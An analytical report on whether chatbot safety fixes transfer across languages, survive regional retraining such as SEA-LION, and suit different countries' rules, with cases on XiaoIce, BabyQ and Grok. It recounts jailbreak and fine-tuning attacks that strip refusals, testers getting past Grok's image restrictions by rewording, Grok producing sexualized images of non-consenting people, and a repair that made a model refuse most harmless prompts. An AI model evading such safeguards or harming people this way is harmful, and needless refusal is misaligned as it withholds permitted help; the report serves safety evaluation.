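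Balanced training in the experiment used 12 times as many examples, so its advantage in the larger model may come partly from quantity. The models had also learned to refuse before other developers removed that tendency, so English training may have restored refusal more easily than it could have taught it from scratch. Abu Shairah and colleagues found a usable safety direction in a Llama model that its developers had deliberately trained to ignore safety, which shows that traces of refusal can remain after developers remove it.

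Despite its good result, the smaller model replied less often in the user's own language after English training. The share of such replies dropped by nearly 40 percent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, a problem the larger model didn't have. A Slovak user who gets a refusal in English is safe from the harmful answer but may not understand the reply, and the attack success rate doesn't measure this. A company should therefore also check the language of the replies.

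The researchers also trained the smaller model on one language at a time. Refusals carried over better between related languages. After training on Portuguese, the attack success rate was 2.1 percent in Spanish but 23.7 percent in Slovak. After training on Polish, it was 5.6 percent in Czech and 19.6 percent in Latvian. Training on English still worked better than training on the related language in every obviously related pair, with rates of 0.4 percent in Spanish and 2.4 percent in Czech. Training on Latvian carried over worst, leaving a rate of 35 percent in English. A company that fixes its chatbot in a small language first shouldn't expect the fix to carry over to its larger markets.

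Zhang, Xie and colleagues got much more erratic results when they trained safety neurons on English examples only. On AdvBench-x, Llama's average attack success rate fell from 30.2 to 7.2 percent and Qwen's from 15.6 to 12.2, but Gemma's rose from 7.8 to 42.9. The English training evidently damaged refusals Gemma already had, which is worse than failing to carry over. A company that tested such a fix only in English could easily miss this damage.

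### Repairs with examples in several languages

Adding translations of the same examples made the repair far more reliable. The average rate on AdvBench-x fell to 1.1 percent or less in all three models. Zhang, Xie and colleagues then trained Llama again, leaving out one language at a time. Without Nepali examples, the AdvBench-x rate in Nepali still fell from 26.7 to 6.5 percent, and without Bengali examples, the rate in Bengali fell from roughly 70 to 13 percent.

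Miao and colleagues got a similar result by training only the safety pathways. When they left each of five languages out of training in turn, Gemma's average rate of unsafe answers in the omitted language fell from 3.7 to 0.7 percent on AdvBench-x and from 10.1 to 3.9 percent on MultiJail. Training in several languages therefore seems to improve safety in other languages too, as Neuwinger and colleagues found with ordinary safety training.

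The choice of neurons may matter less than the choice of examples. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained random neurons on the multilingual examples, Gemma's rate on AdvBench-x fell from 7.8 to 1.5 percent, and Llama's fell from 30.2 to 5.2 percent. Training the selected neurons instead lowered the rates to 0.3 percent for Gemma and 0.2 percent for Llama. Selecting neurons clearly helped, but the multilingual examples accounted for most of the drop in these two models.

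The two papers also report different results for ordinary training with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. On MultiJail, Gemma's attack success rate after LoRA training was 33.1 percent in the first paper and 2.5 percent in the second, where LoRA did as well as the pathway method. The first paper lists the same two LoRA scores for Gemma and Llama, which may be a copying error. Its claim that its method beats ordinary training therefore needs an independent check.

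Sparse weight editing requires no training. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) first amplified a model's English safety neurons. This reduced harmful answers in several languages, but by very different amounts. Safety neurons in low-resource languages overlapped less with the English ones, and the researchers argue that amplification in those languages only strengthens a pattern that points the wrong way. In the earlier example, doubling a Hausa difference of (−3, 4) would still leave it at a right angle to the refusal direction.

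Their method corrects the pattern itself. It calculates a small change to the weights of the safety neurons, called ΔW, by minimizing the sum of three terms:

‖X_low ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X_low is the activations of harmful requests in low-resource languages, and D is the gap between the safety neurons' responses to these requests and to their English versions. The first term is small when the change, ΔW, closes this gap. The second is small when the change hardly affects harmless requests, X_safe, and the third keeps the change small overall. γ and λ set the weights of the last two terms. The researchers also limit ΔW to a few directions so that it can't fit every quirk of a small set of examples. A computer can find the best ΔW in one calculation.

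They tested the edit with 313 harmful requests per language. In Qwen2.5-7B, it cut harmful answers from 39 to 9 in Japanese, from 48 to 24 in Hebrew and from 98 to 60 in Bengali. That is a drop of about three quarters in Japanese but only two fifths in Bengali, which had the most harmful answers to begin with. In two Llama models, harmful answers in Hebrew increased slightly. Combining the edit with MPO, a method of multilingual safety training, reduced Qwen's harmful answers in Bengali to 11, compared with 25 for MPO alone.

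All these repairs cost fairly little on tests of knowledge. The models, languages and test requests differ, so the table doesn't rank the methods.

| Repair | Model | Average attack success rate, before and after | Multilingual knowledge score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English refusal training | Llama-3.1-70B, refusals removed | 67.9% → 5.1% | 73.0 → 72.9 |
| Balanced refusal training | Llama-3.1-70B, refusals removed | 67.9% → 0.5% | 73.0 → 72.7 |
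| Multilingual training of safety neurons | Gemma-2-9B | 7.8% → 0.3% | 79.0 → 79.4 |
| Multilingual training of safety pathways | Llama-3.1-8B | 24.4% → 1.0% | 51.9 → 51.4 |
| Sparse weight editing | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% → 5.7% | 49.4 → 49.2 |

Knowledge tests can miss other losses. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that their smaller model wrote less fluently and less correctly after training, particularly in low-resource languages. Knowledge tests also don't detect whether a model refuses harmless requests, so companies should test a repair with such requests too, in every language they care about.

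### When an English fix should carry over

Ivanova (2026) provides the most direct evidence in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, which repeats Wang and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages: Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia). The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests before and after Ivanova added the English refusal direction.

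| Language | Compliance before | Compliance after | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 0.046 |

Ivanova concludes that the refusal direction carries over to other languages to varying degrees. Pushing the model along it eliminated almost all harmful replies in Belarusian, where the model already refused about three quarters of harmful requests. The push prevented more harmful replies in Tajik and Bashkir, but the model still complied with over two fifths of the requests. Some of the Tajik and Bashkir replies counted as compliance may have been muddled rather than harmful.

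Ivanova also removed the English direction. The model already refused few requests in Tajik and Bashkir, so compliance had little room to rise. Ivanova therefore divided each increase by the largest possible increase. For example, a rise from 88 to 94 percent counts as one half, because compliance could have risen by at most 12 points. By this measure, removing the English direction eliminated more than half of the refusals in both languages, so the few refusals that occurred there depended largely on the shared mechanism.

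Directions calculated from Tajik or Bashkir requests had little or no such effect, even in their own languages. This is expected if the model hardly ever refuses in those languages, because the difference between harmful and harmless requests would then mostly reflect their subjects rather than refusal.

Before relying on an English fix, a company can therefore check how often the chatbot already refuses other harmful requests in the target language. If it refuses most of them, requests in that language are probably reaching the shared mechanism, and a stronger tendency to refuse should carry over well. If it refuses hardly any, the company should expect a partial improvement at best. This check is easier than measuring activations and probably more reliable, given how badly the silhouette score predicted Llama's behavior in Yoruba. The company still has to test the fix itself afterwards,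 since Gemma refused well in most languages before English training damaged it.

If the check gives a poor result, the company should add translated examples to the repair. The experiments that left out one language suggest that a company operating in 80 languages doesn't need examples in all of them. But the languages left out, such as Bengali and Nepali, have far more text than Twi or Bashkir, so skipping a language may not work for those with the least text.

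It is harder to predict whether a fix for one specific fault will carry over to other languages. These experiments strengthened refusals of harmful requests in general, while a company that wants to block one recipe would rather not change anything else. If the model already treats poisons as harmful in Portuguese, a few English examples about drain cleaner may be enough to cover Portuguese too. If the fix depends on the model learning that a particular combination of products is dangerous, the model also has to recognize those products in the other language, and a stronger refusal direction won't help it do that.

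The answer for a given language can also differ between models. Llama's internal representations of Swahili requests contained over a quarter of its English refusal direction, while Mistral's pointed slightly away from Mistral's own English refusal direction. A company that replaces the model behind its Swahili chatbot therefore has to repeat the test, even if the old model passed.

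## Whether a fix survives retraining for a local market

Suppose the Kenyan firm finds that the repaired American model refuses to give the recipe for poisonous gas in Swahili. The firm then retrains the model on Swahili text to make it more fluent. The third premise of the argument for fixing once is that the model will still refuse after this retraining.

Evidence since 2023 suggests that safety fixes may not fully survive retraining. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that training on harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's refusals, though less than training on harmful data does. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) found that after training on harmful examples in one language, two open models gave far more unsafe answers in other languages too, while still answering general knowledge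 questions in those languages. That experiment sabotaged the models deliberately, so it doesn't show how much safety would be lost when a well-meaning local team retrains a model.

### How a local team retrains a model

Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-LION*, describe the process in detail. SEA-LION is a family of open models for Southeast Asia, made by the research program AI Singapore. One of them began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already follows instructions. The team retrained it in several steps:

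1. The model learned to predict 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text. About 55 percent was in Southeast Asian languages, 25 percent in English and 20 percent computer code.
2. It learned to follow instructions from about 9.5 million mostly English examples, then from another 7.3 million, of which 5 million were in Southeast Asian languages.
3. It learned from pairs of better and worse answers to give the kind of answer people prefer.
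4. At several points, the team merged models, which means combining the weights of related models into one, for example by averaging them.

*OpenSeal* (2026) reports that the makers of two other regional models, Sailor 2 and SeaLLM 3, also started from existing multilingual models and trained them further on regional text.

The first step can weaken refusals because ordinary text contains hardly any examples of a chatbot declining a request. Ng and colleagues don't report refusal rates, but they found that this step made the model worse at following instructions, which models usually learn to do at about the same stage as refusing. Its score on an English instruction-following test fell from 77 to about 59, then rose to 79 after the second round of instruction training. Refusals may not recover as well, because most instruction examples teach a model to answer. Training on preferences can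 weaken refusals further if the preferred answer is usually the more helpful one.

Merging can also restore safety behavior. The SEA-LION team merged the original Llama back into its model to recover skills lost in training, and this may have restored some of the original's refusals too.

### Why harmless examples can be enough

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that harmless training data can still damage a model's safety. Training on Portuguese grammar lessons, for example, changes many weights, including some that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. If the data include no such requests, the training doesn't correct this damage.

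In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,000 harmless examples. They checked that none dealt with safety, translated them from English into eight other languages, and trained six small models on one language at a time. Before and after training, they sent each model 440 harmful requests in English and in the training language. The table shows how often three of the models complied.

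| Model | Training language | Complied in English, before and after | Complied in the training language, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | Same as English |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | Same as English |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
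| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Training on the Portuguese examples more than tripled Gemma's compliance with harmful requests in Portuguese. With gentler training settings, compliance still rose to 42.5 percent. Qwen appeared much safer after training, but it also complied with fewer harmless requests, so it had probably just become less capable.

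Testing only in English can be misleading. After a larger model, Gemma-3-4B, was trained in other languages, it generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English. But the version trained on Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far the training shifted the models' internal separation of harmful and harmless requests. Training in English caused the largest shift in five of the six models, yet it often changed compliance the least. A firm therefore can't judge the damage by how much the model has changed internally.

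These experiments used far less data than a regional model needs, and they used training settings that change a model quickly. The effect also depends on the model. In a smaller test, Llama-3.1-8B complied with more harmful English requests after training, while two Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights complied with fewer.

### Regional models compared with their originals

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the original Llama3-8B with two retrained versions. The Thai company SCBX trained one on Thai data, and the research center AI Sweden trained the other on Nordic-language data. The study combined ten harmful English requests with 75 jailbreak prompts, for 750 attempts on each model.

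| Model | Harmful answers to the plain requests | Attack success rate with jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama3-8B | 0 of 10 | 15.6% |
| Thai version | 1 of 10 | 34.0% |
| Nordic version | 5 of 10 | 70.8% |

Attacks succeeded about twice as often on the Thai version as on the original, and more than four times as often on the Nordic one. The Nordic model may be an unusually bad case, because its retraining seems to have gone wrong in other ways too. Native speakers rated the fluency of its Norwegian answers at 1.3 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the original Llama.

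The study doesn't show how well the Thai version refuses in Thai, since the requests were in English. It also tested Exaone, a Korean model with an attack success rate of 36.5 percent, but Exaone has no unadapted version to compare it with.

The comparison also can't show whether the two versions lost their refusals or never had them. Developers often publish an open model in two forms, before and after training it to follow instructions and refuse requests. A local team that starts from the earlier form has to teach refusals itself. The newest SEA-LION models, for example, were built from the earlier form of models by the American company NVIDIA.

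Retraining made a much smaller difference in Singlish, the English-based creole spoken in Singapore. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) compared the original Llama 3-8B with SEA-LION v2.1, a version adapted to Southeast Asian languages, on 12,500 unsafe prompts based on posts from Singaporean forums. The original refused 15.6 percent of them and SEA-LION 9.3 percent. The share of toxic replies rose from 47.0 to 50.5 percent. On a separate English test about minority groups, it rose from 16.3 to 19.5 percent. Retraining made the model somewhat less safe, but the original refused so few of the Singlish prompts that its refusal rate could not have fallen far.

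A regional developer can miss such losses if the usual tests don't cover them. In early 2025, the safety part of *SEA-HELM* (2025), a set of tests for models in Southeast Asian languages, measured only whether a model could detect toxic text, and only in four languages. A model can be good at detecting toxic text and still answer harmful requests.

### When the local version is safer

Local developers can also make a model safer than the original, particularly against harms that the original's developer knows little about. For example, a Thai team is more likely than an American one to anticipate requests for a post claiming that sky lanterns don't endanger aircraft.

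That request comes from *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), which compared three SEA-LION models with their unadapted counterparts on general requests and on requests that native speakers wrote about local topics. The table shows the percentage of replies that were safe.

| Model | General, English | General, local languages | Local topics, English | Local topics, local languages |
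|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.9 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| SEA-LION version (v3) | 96.3 | 94.2 | 91.3 | 80.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.9 | 91.8 | 85.6 | 72.1 |
| SEA-LION version (v3) | 94.1 | 90.1 | 88.7 | 81.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 94.8 | 95.2 | 88.9 | 84.7 |
| SEA-LION version (v4) | 95.3 | 94.3 | 88.1 | 83.8 |

The SEA-LION version of Llama was safer than the original on every measure. The smaller Gemma version did slightly worse than the original on general requests but much better on local topics, which is consistent with training that added local knowledge and slightly weakened general safety. The larger Gemma version was about as safe as the original. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that regional training improved safety on local topics, but their figures clearly support this for only two of the three models.

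About half of the requests were harmless, so the models may have failed on harmful requests up to twice as often as the table suggests. Gemma-3-27B judged the replies on local topics in local languages, including its own replies, which could have biased the scores in its favor. The columns for how often the models answered instead of refusing repeat the same numbers for different models, probably because of a copying error, so they can't show whether the SEA-LION models became safer just by refusing more. Several of the researchers work for AI Singapore, which makes SEA-LION.

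It is also unclear which step improved safety. Ng and colleagues used other chat models to write many of the instruction examples, and those models may have declined harmful requests. Merging may have helped as well.

*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore's report on its newest models, gives mixed results. It scores how well models recognize unsafe prompts and replies, on a scale where zero is about as good as guessing. After retraining, the larger model's score rose from 0 to 65.6 in Tamil and from 21.4 to 34.7 in Malay, but fell from 55.2 to 49.3 in Indonesian and from 45.2 to 41.9 in Filipino. These scores don't show how refusals changed, because a model that recognizes an unsafe prompt may still answer it.

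### Restoring refusals with local examples

Lim and colleagues provide much stronger evidence that a local team can improve safety, because they measured the same model before and after a fix. They trained SEA-LION v2.1 on 25,000 examples, half unsafe and half harmless, based on posts from the same forums. For the unsafe prompts, GPT-4o wrote refusals using a list of harmful Singlish terms.

The researchers compared several training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. DPO requires a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, while KTO only requires each answer to be labeled good or bad.

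| Version | Toxic replies to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3-8B | 47.0% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| SEA-LION v2.1 | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning and KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| After DPO alone | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |

With supervised fine-tuning and KTO, the local version became far safer in Singlish than the original Llama and refused harmless prompts only slightly more often. Toxic replies fell by 83 percent, not the 99 percent given in the paper's summary. The 83 percent figure may understate the improvement, because the model refused 99.6 percent of unsafe prompts, so nearly all the replies counted as toxic must also have counted as refusals. Perhaps some refusals were counted as toxic because they repeated the offensive words.

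DPO caused severe over-blocking because it used only unsafe prompts. It needs pairs of answers to compare, and the harmless prompts had only one answer each. When the researchers left the harmless examples out of the KTO step too, the model refused 30.6 percent of harmless prompts. A local team therefore needs harmless local examples as well as harmful ones, or it may teach the model to refuse ordinary Singlish.

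The test prompts came from the same collection as the training examples, so the model might do worse on new slang or other kinds of harm. Supervised fine-tuning followed by KTO lowered scores on general English tests by about 3 percent on average. Those tests don't measure whether the model's Singlish became less natural.

### Adding back a weight difference

A team without enough local safety examples can try to restore refusals by arithmetic:

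repaired model = local model + k × (safe model − base model)

Each model in the formula stands for its full set of weights. The local model is the retrained copy, the safe model is the original with its safety training, and the base model is the original without it. Subtracting the base model from the safe model gives the changes that safety training made, and k sets how much of this difference to add to the local model.

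*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), which proposed this method under the name RESTA, explains why it can work. It treats the effect of retraining as a useful change plus an unwanted loss of safety:

local model = safe model + useful change − λ × (safe model − base model)

Here λ (lambda) is how much safety the retraining removed. If k equals λ, the repair cancels the loss and keeps the useful change. Nobody knows λ in advance, so a team has to try several values of k.

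For example, suppose a model had one weight that mattered only for Swahili and one that mattered only for refusals. The Swahili weight is 3.0 in the safe model and 3.4 in the base model, so its safety difference is −0.4. The refusal weight is 3.0 in the safe model and 1.0 in the base model, so its safety difference is 2.0. After the Kenyan firm retrains the safe model, the Swahili weight is 5.0 and the refusal weight is 1.5.

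| k | Swahili weight | Refusal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no repair) | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Setting k to 0.75 returns the refusal weight to its original value, but the Swahili weight loses 0.3 of the 2.0 it gained in retraining. Doubling k doubles that loss and pushes the refusal weight well above its original value, which could make the model refuse harmless requests. Real models don't keep language and refusals in separate weights, so these side effects are harder to predict.

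*LSSF* (2026) describes a related problem with how developers obtain the difference. Breaking a model's safety is easier than building it, so developers can train the safe model on a little harmful data and use the damaged version as the base. But this training also damages general abilities, so the difference includes changes unrelated to safety. The paper's method extracts a few directions that carry most of the safety change and adds only those.

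Krasnodębska and colleagues found that safety training can make a model write worse, so a team still has to check fluency in its own language, ideally by having native speakers compare replies from before and after the repair. The repair may also do little in languages where harmful requests barely trigger the model's refusal mechanism, as Oppong and colleagues found in Twi.

The arithmetic also requires the tables of weights to match. A team that changes how the model splits text into tokens also has to change some of those tables, so it can't simply add the difference to them. AI Singapore kept the original method for SEA-LION v4.8, partly to preserve compatibility. But that method splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as the one in an earlier SEA-LION model, which makes training in those languages less effective.

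### Copies made before the fix

All these methods assume that the local team started from a safe model or has one available. If the Kenyan firm downloaded the model before the American company repaired it, the firm's copy stays unrepaired until someone rebuilds or changes it.

The most obvious solution is to repeat the local retraining, starting from the repaired model. The computing may be fairly cheap for a large organization. *SEA-LION-v4.8* reports a little over five days of training for the smaller model and almost nine for the larger one, or roughly 4,500 and 8,700 graphics-processor hours. At a rental price of $3 per processor per hour, the final training runs would cost about $14,000 and $26,000, not counting staff, data or failed attempts. The retrained model could also lose the fix, so the firm would still have to test it.

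The firm could instead merge the repaired model into its existing copy. AI Singapore did something similar with the smaller SEA-LION v4.8 model, which it built from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and later merged with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. But a newer model isn't necessarily safer in every language. On the test of recognizing unsafe content in Thai, Nano scored 56.7, Lightning 14.1, and the finished SEA-LION model 45.8. These scores don't show how much of the drop from Nano to SEA-LION came from merging, but a firm that merges in a newer model to get one fix may also introduce new faults.

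A third possibility is to transfer only the repair:

updated copy = old copy + k × (repaired model − unrepaired model)

Transferring a fix to a local copy would work best if the company published two versions of its model that differed only in the fix. A normal release changes many other things, and the difference between the two versions' weights would include those changes too. Transferring a new fix is probably harder than restoring refusals the copy once had, because the copy's weights may have changed in ways that make the fix less effective.

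A retrained model can also be retrained again by someone else. AI Singapore retrained Meta's Llama 3-8B as SEA-LION v2.1, and Lim and colleagues, most of them at the Singaporean government's technology agency, retrained SEA-LION for Singlish. If Meta had fixed Llama after AI Singapore copied it, the fix would have reached the Singlish model only if AI Singapore rebuilt SEA-LION from the fixed Llama and Lim's team then repeated its own retraining, or if the team started again from Meta's fixed model.

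Rebuilding a local model on a newer base can still bring back old weights. Ng and colleagues built their next SEA-LION model on the newer Llama 3.1, but they also merged in SEA-LION v2.1 to recover skills lost in training. A team that does this after a safety fix has to check every model it merges, because any of them could predate the fix.

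## When countries differ on what a chatbot must refuse

A safety fix can reach a localized copy, work in its language and survive local retraining, yet still be wrong for the country. The argument for fixing a problem once for all versions also depends on the new country wanting the same requests refused. That is a safe assumption for a poison gas recipe, but not for a joke about a president or a picture of someone in a bikini.

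### Three reasons for a refusal

A chatbot may decline a request because the company refuses it everywhere, because a local law protects people from that kind of harm, or because a government wants to suppress criticism. Users often can't tell which reason applies, since a reply like "let's talk about something else" looks the same in each case. Governments often censor through laws, so the existence of a law doesn't show whether a refusal protects people or suppresses criticism.

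A tester can tell these reasons apart by changing one thing at a time. The tester first sends the same request, in the same language, from another country, then returns to the original country and changes the target, for example by replacing the president with an opposition leader or an ordinary citizen.

| Reason for the refusal | Reply in another country | Reply about another target |
|---|---|---|
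| Company standard | Refusal | Refusal |
| Local law that protects people | Answer | Refusal |
| Political censorship | Usually an answer | Answer |

If a chatbot refuses to write crude insults about the president but readily writes them about the president's rivals, the rule it follows protects the president, regardless of what the law calls it. If it refuses in both cases, it may be following an ordinary rule against abuse.

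The test can mislead when a company avoids politics altogether, as Microsoft did with Zo, because the chatbot dodges questions about everyone. Testers also need to try each request several times. The company's openness is another clue, since a company that follows an ordinary law can usually name it. Nobody seems to have run such a test on the chatbots in the cases below, so the evidence for them comes from news reports.

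### XiaoIce and BabyQ in China

In November 2016 Microsoft confirmed that XiaoIce, its Chinese-language chatbot, filtered "a range of topics" (Lui, 2016, *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*). CNNMoney and China Digital Times had reported that the bot dodged questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and a mocking nickname for President Xi Jinping. When a user mentioned toppling the Communist Party, XiaoIce asked whether the user thought the bot was stupid, since any answer would end up in a screenshot. Microsoft didn't say whether its filter covered politics.

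The subjects XiaoIce avoided suggest censorship, as does Microsoft's silence about them. But XiaoIce also declined to discuss Donald Trump, whom Chinese censors had less reason to protect. Microsoft may have blocked some political topics just to avoid controversy. Finding out how many would require asking matched questions about Chinese and foreign politicians.

The filter did not prevent a scandal the following summer. The Chinese company Tencent offered XiaoIce on its messaging service QQ under the name XiaoBing, along with BabyQ, a bot from the Chinese firm Turing Robot. XiaoBing reportedly told users that its "China dream is to go to America", and BabyQ said no when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Darrow (2017) reported in *Uh Oh* that Tencent took both bots offline in the first week of August 2017.

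A filter that blocks forbidden subjects could easily miss both answers, because the "China dream" is one of Xi's own patriotic slogans, and BabyQ's "no", like Rinna's "yes" about Hitler, is harmless without the question.

Tencent withdrew the bots only from QQ. The Register's *Off-messenger* (2017) reports that a test version of BabyQ on Turing Robot's website still answered "No" after the bots disappeared from QQ. On August 4, two days after the removal, Reuters asked the website version several times whether it liked the party, and it suggested changing the topic. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese rebel chatbots BabyQ and XiaoBing re-educated after rogue rants* (2017), it also deflected questions about Taiwan and about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate who had died in July.

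Turing Robot had apparently made its own fix, although it did not comment. The before-and-after comparison is rough because different people asked slightly different questions and BabyQ may not have answered consistently. Still, both versions served Chinese users in Chinese, so differences in language or local values can't explain the delay. Tencent could remove the bot from its own service but had no control over Turing Robot's website.

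The fix worked in the sense that the bot stopped giving the offending answer. But it made the bot worse for users who wanted to know about Liu Xiaobo, and a company with versions in other countries would have good reason to keep such a fix out of them.

### Insults to the president of Turkey

In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a ban on access to Grok. According to The Independent's *What you need to know about Grok and the controversies surrounding it*, a pro-government news channel reported that Grok had posted vulgarities about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his late mother in reply to users on X. Other outlets reported insults to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Ankara's public prosecutor asked for restrictions under the internet law, citing a threat to public order, and a criminal court agreed.

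Many companies would stop a chatbot from posting obscenities about anyone's dead mother, whatever the country. But Turkish law makes it a crime to insult the president, so a chatbot that strictly obeyed the law might have to refuse political satire that people elsewhere can read freely.

Grok's antisemitic posts appeared in the same month, and xAI blamed them on outdated standing instructions. If the same instructions caused the Turkish insults, removing them would have reduced the vulgarity in both countries, but it would not have settled how much mockery of Erdoğan the chatbot should refuse to write in Turkey.

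### Two kinds of fix for Grok's images

The dispute over Grok's images in January 2026 concerned a harm that many more governments recognize. A feature introduced in late December 2025 let X users edit photographs with Grok, and many used it to make the people in them appear undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. The estimate included 23,000 images that appeared to show children, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026).

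On January 2 India ordered X to remove unlawful content. X took down about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts, Telegraph India reported. A week later xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still let people make images without subscribing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Indonesia blocked Grok entirely the next day, and Malaysia followed a day later, according to Kurdistan24's *X Moves to Restrict Grok After Global Backlash Over Sexualized AI Images*. Like SimSimi's withdrawals, these blocks stopped harmless uses along with the abuse.

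X announced its main repair on January 14. It consisted of several measures with different scopes:

| Measure | Users affected | Part of the product |
|---|---|---|
| No editing of photos to show real people in revealing clothing | Everyone | The Grok account on X |
| No generating of images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | People in places where such images are illegal | The Grok account and Grok in X |
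| Image creation and editing only for paying subscribers | Everyone | The Grok account on X |

The ban on editing is a company standard, at least on paper, while the geoblock follows local law. This difference is odd, because a fake picture of a real woman in her underwear harms her in much the same way whether Grok edits a photograph or generates the whole image.

X also did not list the countries covered by the geoblock, although Britain was one of them. Hindustan Times' *Putting Grok back in the bottle?* reported that the announcement did not make clear whether it applied to the Grok app and website. A user who met a refusal on X might therefore only have to switch to the app or website.

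### Whether the restrictions held

Journalists and campaigners kept testing Grok, and they kept getting sexualized images.

| Date in 2026 | Who tested or investigated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | The Verge, in Britain | Grok still undressed women through X's apps and websites, often after a change of wording |
| January 14–16 | Reuters, in the US and Britain | Sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests |
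| January 27–28 | Reuters, in the US and Britain | Sexualized images for 29 of 43 requests |
| March 9 | Offlimits, a Dutch center against online abuse | One sexualized video of a real person |
| April | NBC News | Grok still undressed real people |
| June | WIRED | Dozens of sexualized images and videos, some of them photorealistic |

The British result shows how narrow the geoblock was. *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people* (Thubron, 2026) reports that Grok politely refused a plain request for such a picture there, but The Verge could get around the refusal with free accounts. Grok also put men in bikinis, so its refusals seem to have depended on the person's sex, although X's rule did not.

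In the most informative test, described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked the Grok chatbot to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses and told it that they had not consented. The share of requests that succeeded fell from 82 to 67 percent in two weeks. With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance, and xAI didn't say whether it had changed anything.

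Grok called only seven of the 24 failed requests inappropriate. In other cases it gave an error message, didn't respond, or drew somebody else. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests every time, so more reliable refusal was technically possible.

Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced the same flood of images. The fix therefore worked best on the account X had named in its announcement, where outsiders could also most easily see the results. The published figures combine American and British requests, so they can't show whether the geoblock made any difference in Britain.

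*Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a think tank's analysis from mid-January, which found that an overwhelming majority of the Grok users' content it examined showed nudity or sexual activity. This finding is harder to interpret because Grok had a "spicy mode" for adult content, and pictures of imaginary adults would not have broken the new rules.

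The Dutch test mattered mainly because of its timing. On March 9, the same day X and xAI wrote to Offlimits rejecting any suggestion that Grok could still make such content, Offlimits used it to make a sexualized video from a single photograph. One video doesn't show how often Grok complied, but it was enough to give a court reasonable doubt about the companies' assurance.

By June, users were getting past the restrictions with veiled descriptions instead of direct requests, according to InternetUA's summary of WIRED's findings, *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Canada's privacy commissioner had seen no evidence that the new limits worked. Because each tester used different requests, their results can't show whether Grok became safer between January and June.

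### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The Amsterdam court's order of March 26 forbids xAI from making or spreading sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. Blocking users in the Netherlands would not be enough to comply, because someone in Belgium could upload a photograph of a woman who lives in Utrecht.

Metro's *Rechter verbiedt uitkleedfunctie in chatbot Grok* (2026) reports that the judge declined the claimants' request for a worldwide ban. Yet the claimants' lawyer told Jahangir that the companies had to stop offering the function everywhere. In practice, the order may have much the same effect as a worldwide ban. It gives no rights to a woman in Brussels, but xAI can't tell from a photograph where she lives, so the surest way for it to comply is to stop Grok from undressing anyone. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

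Britain has gone further with geoblocks. In October 2026 Ofcom, the media regulator, reported that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had restricted pornographic images in the standalone Grok service for people with British internet addresses. The company had also stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. Ofcom negotiated these changes even though gaps in the law kept it from investigating the creation of illegal images in the standalone service.

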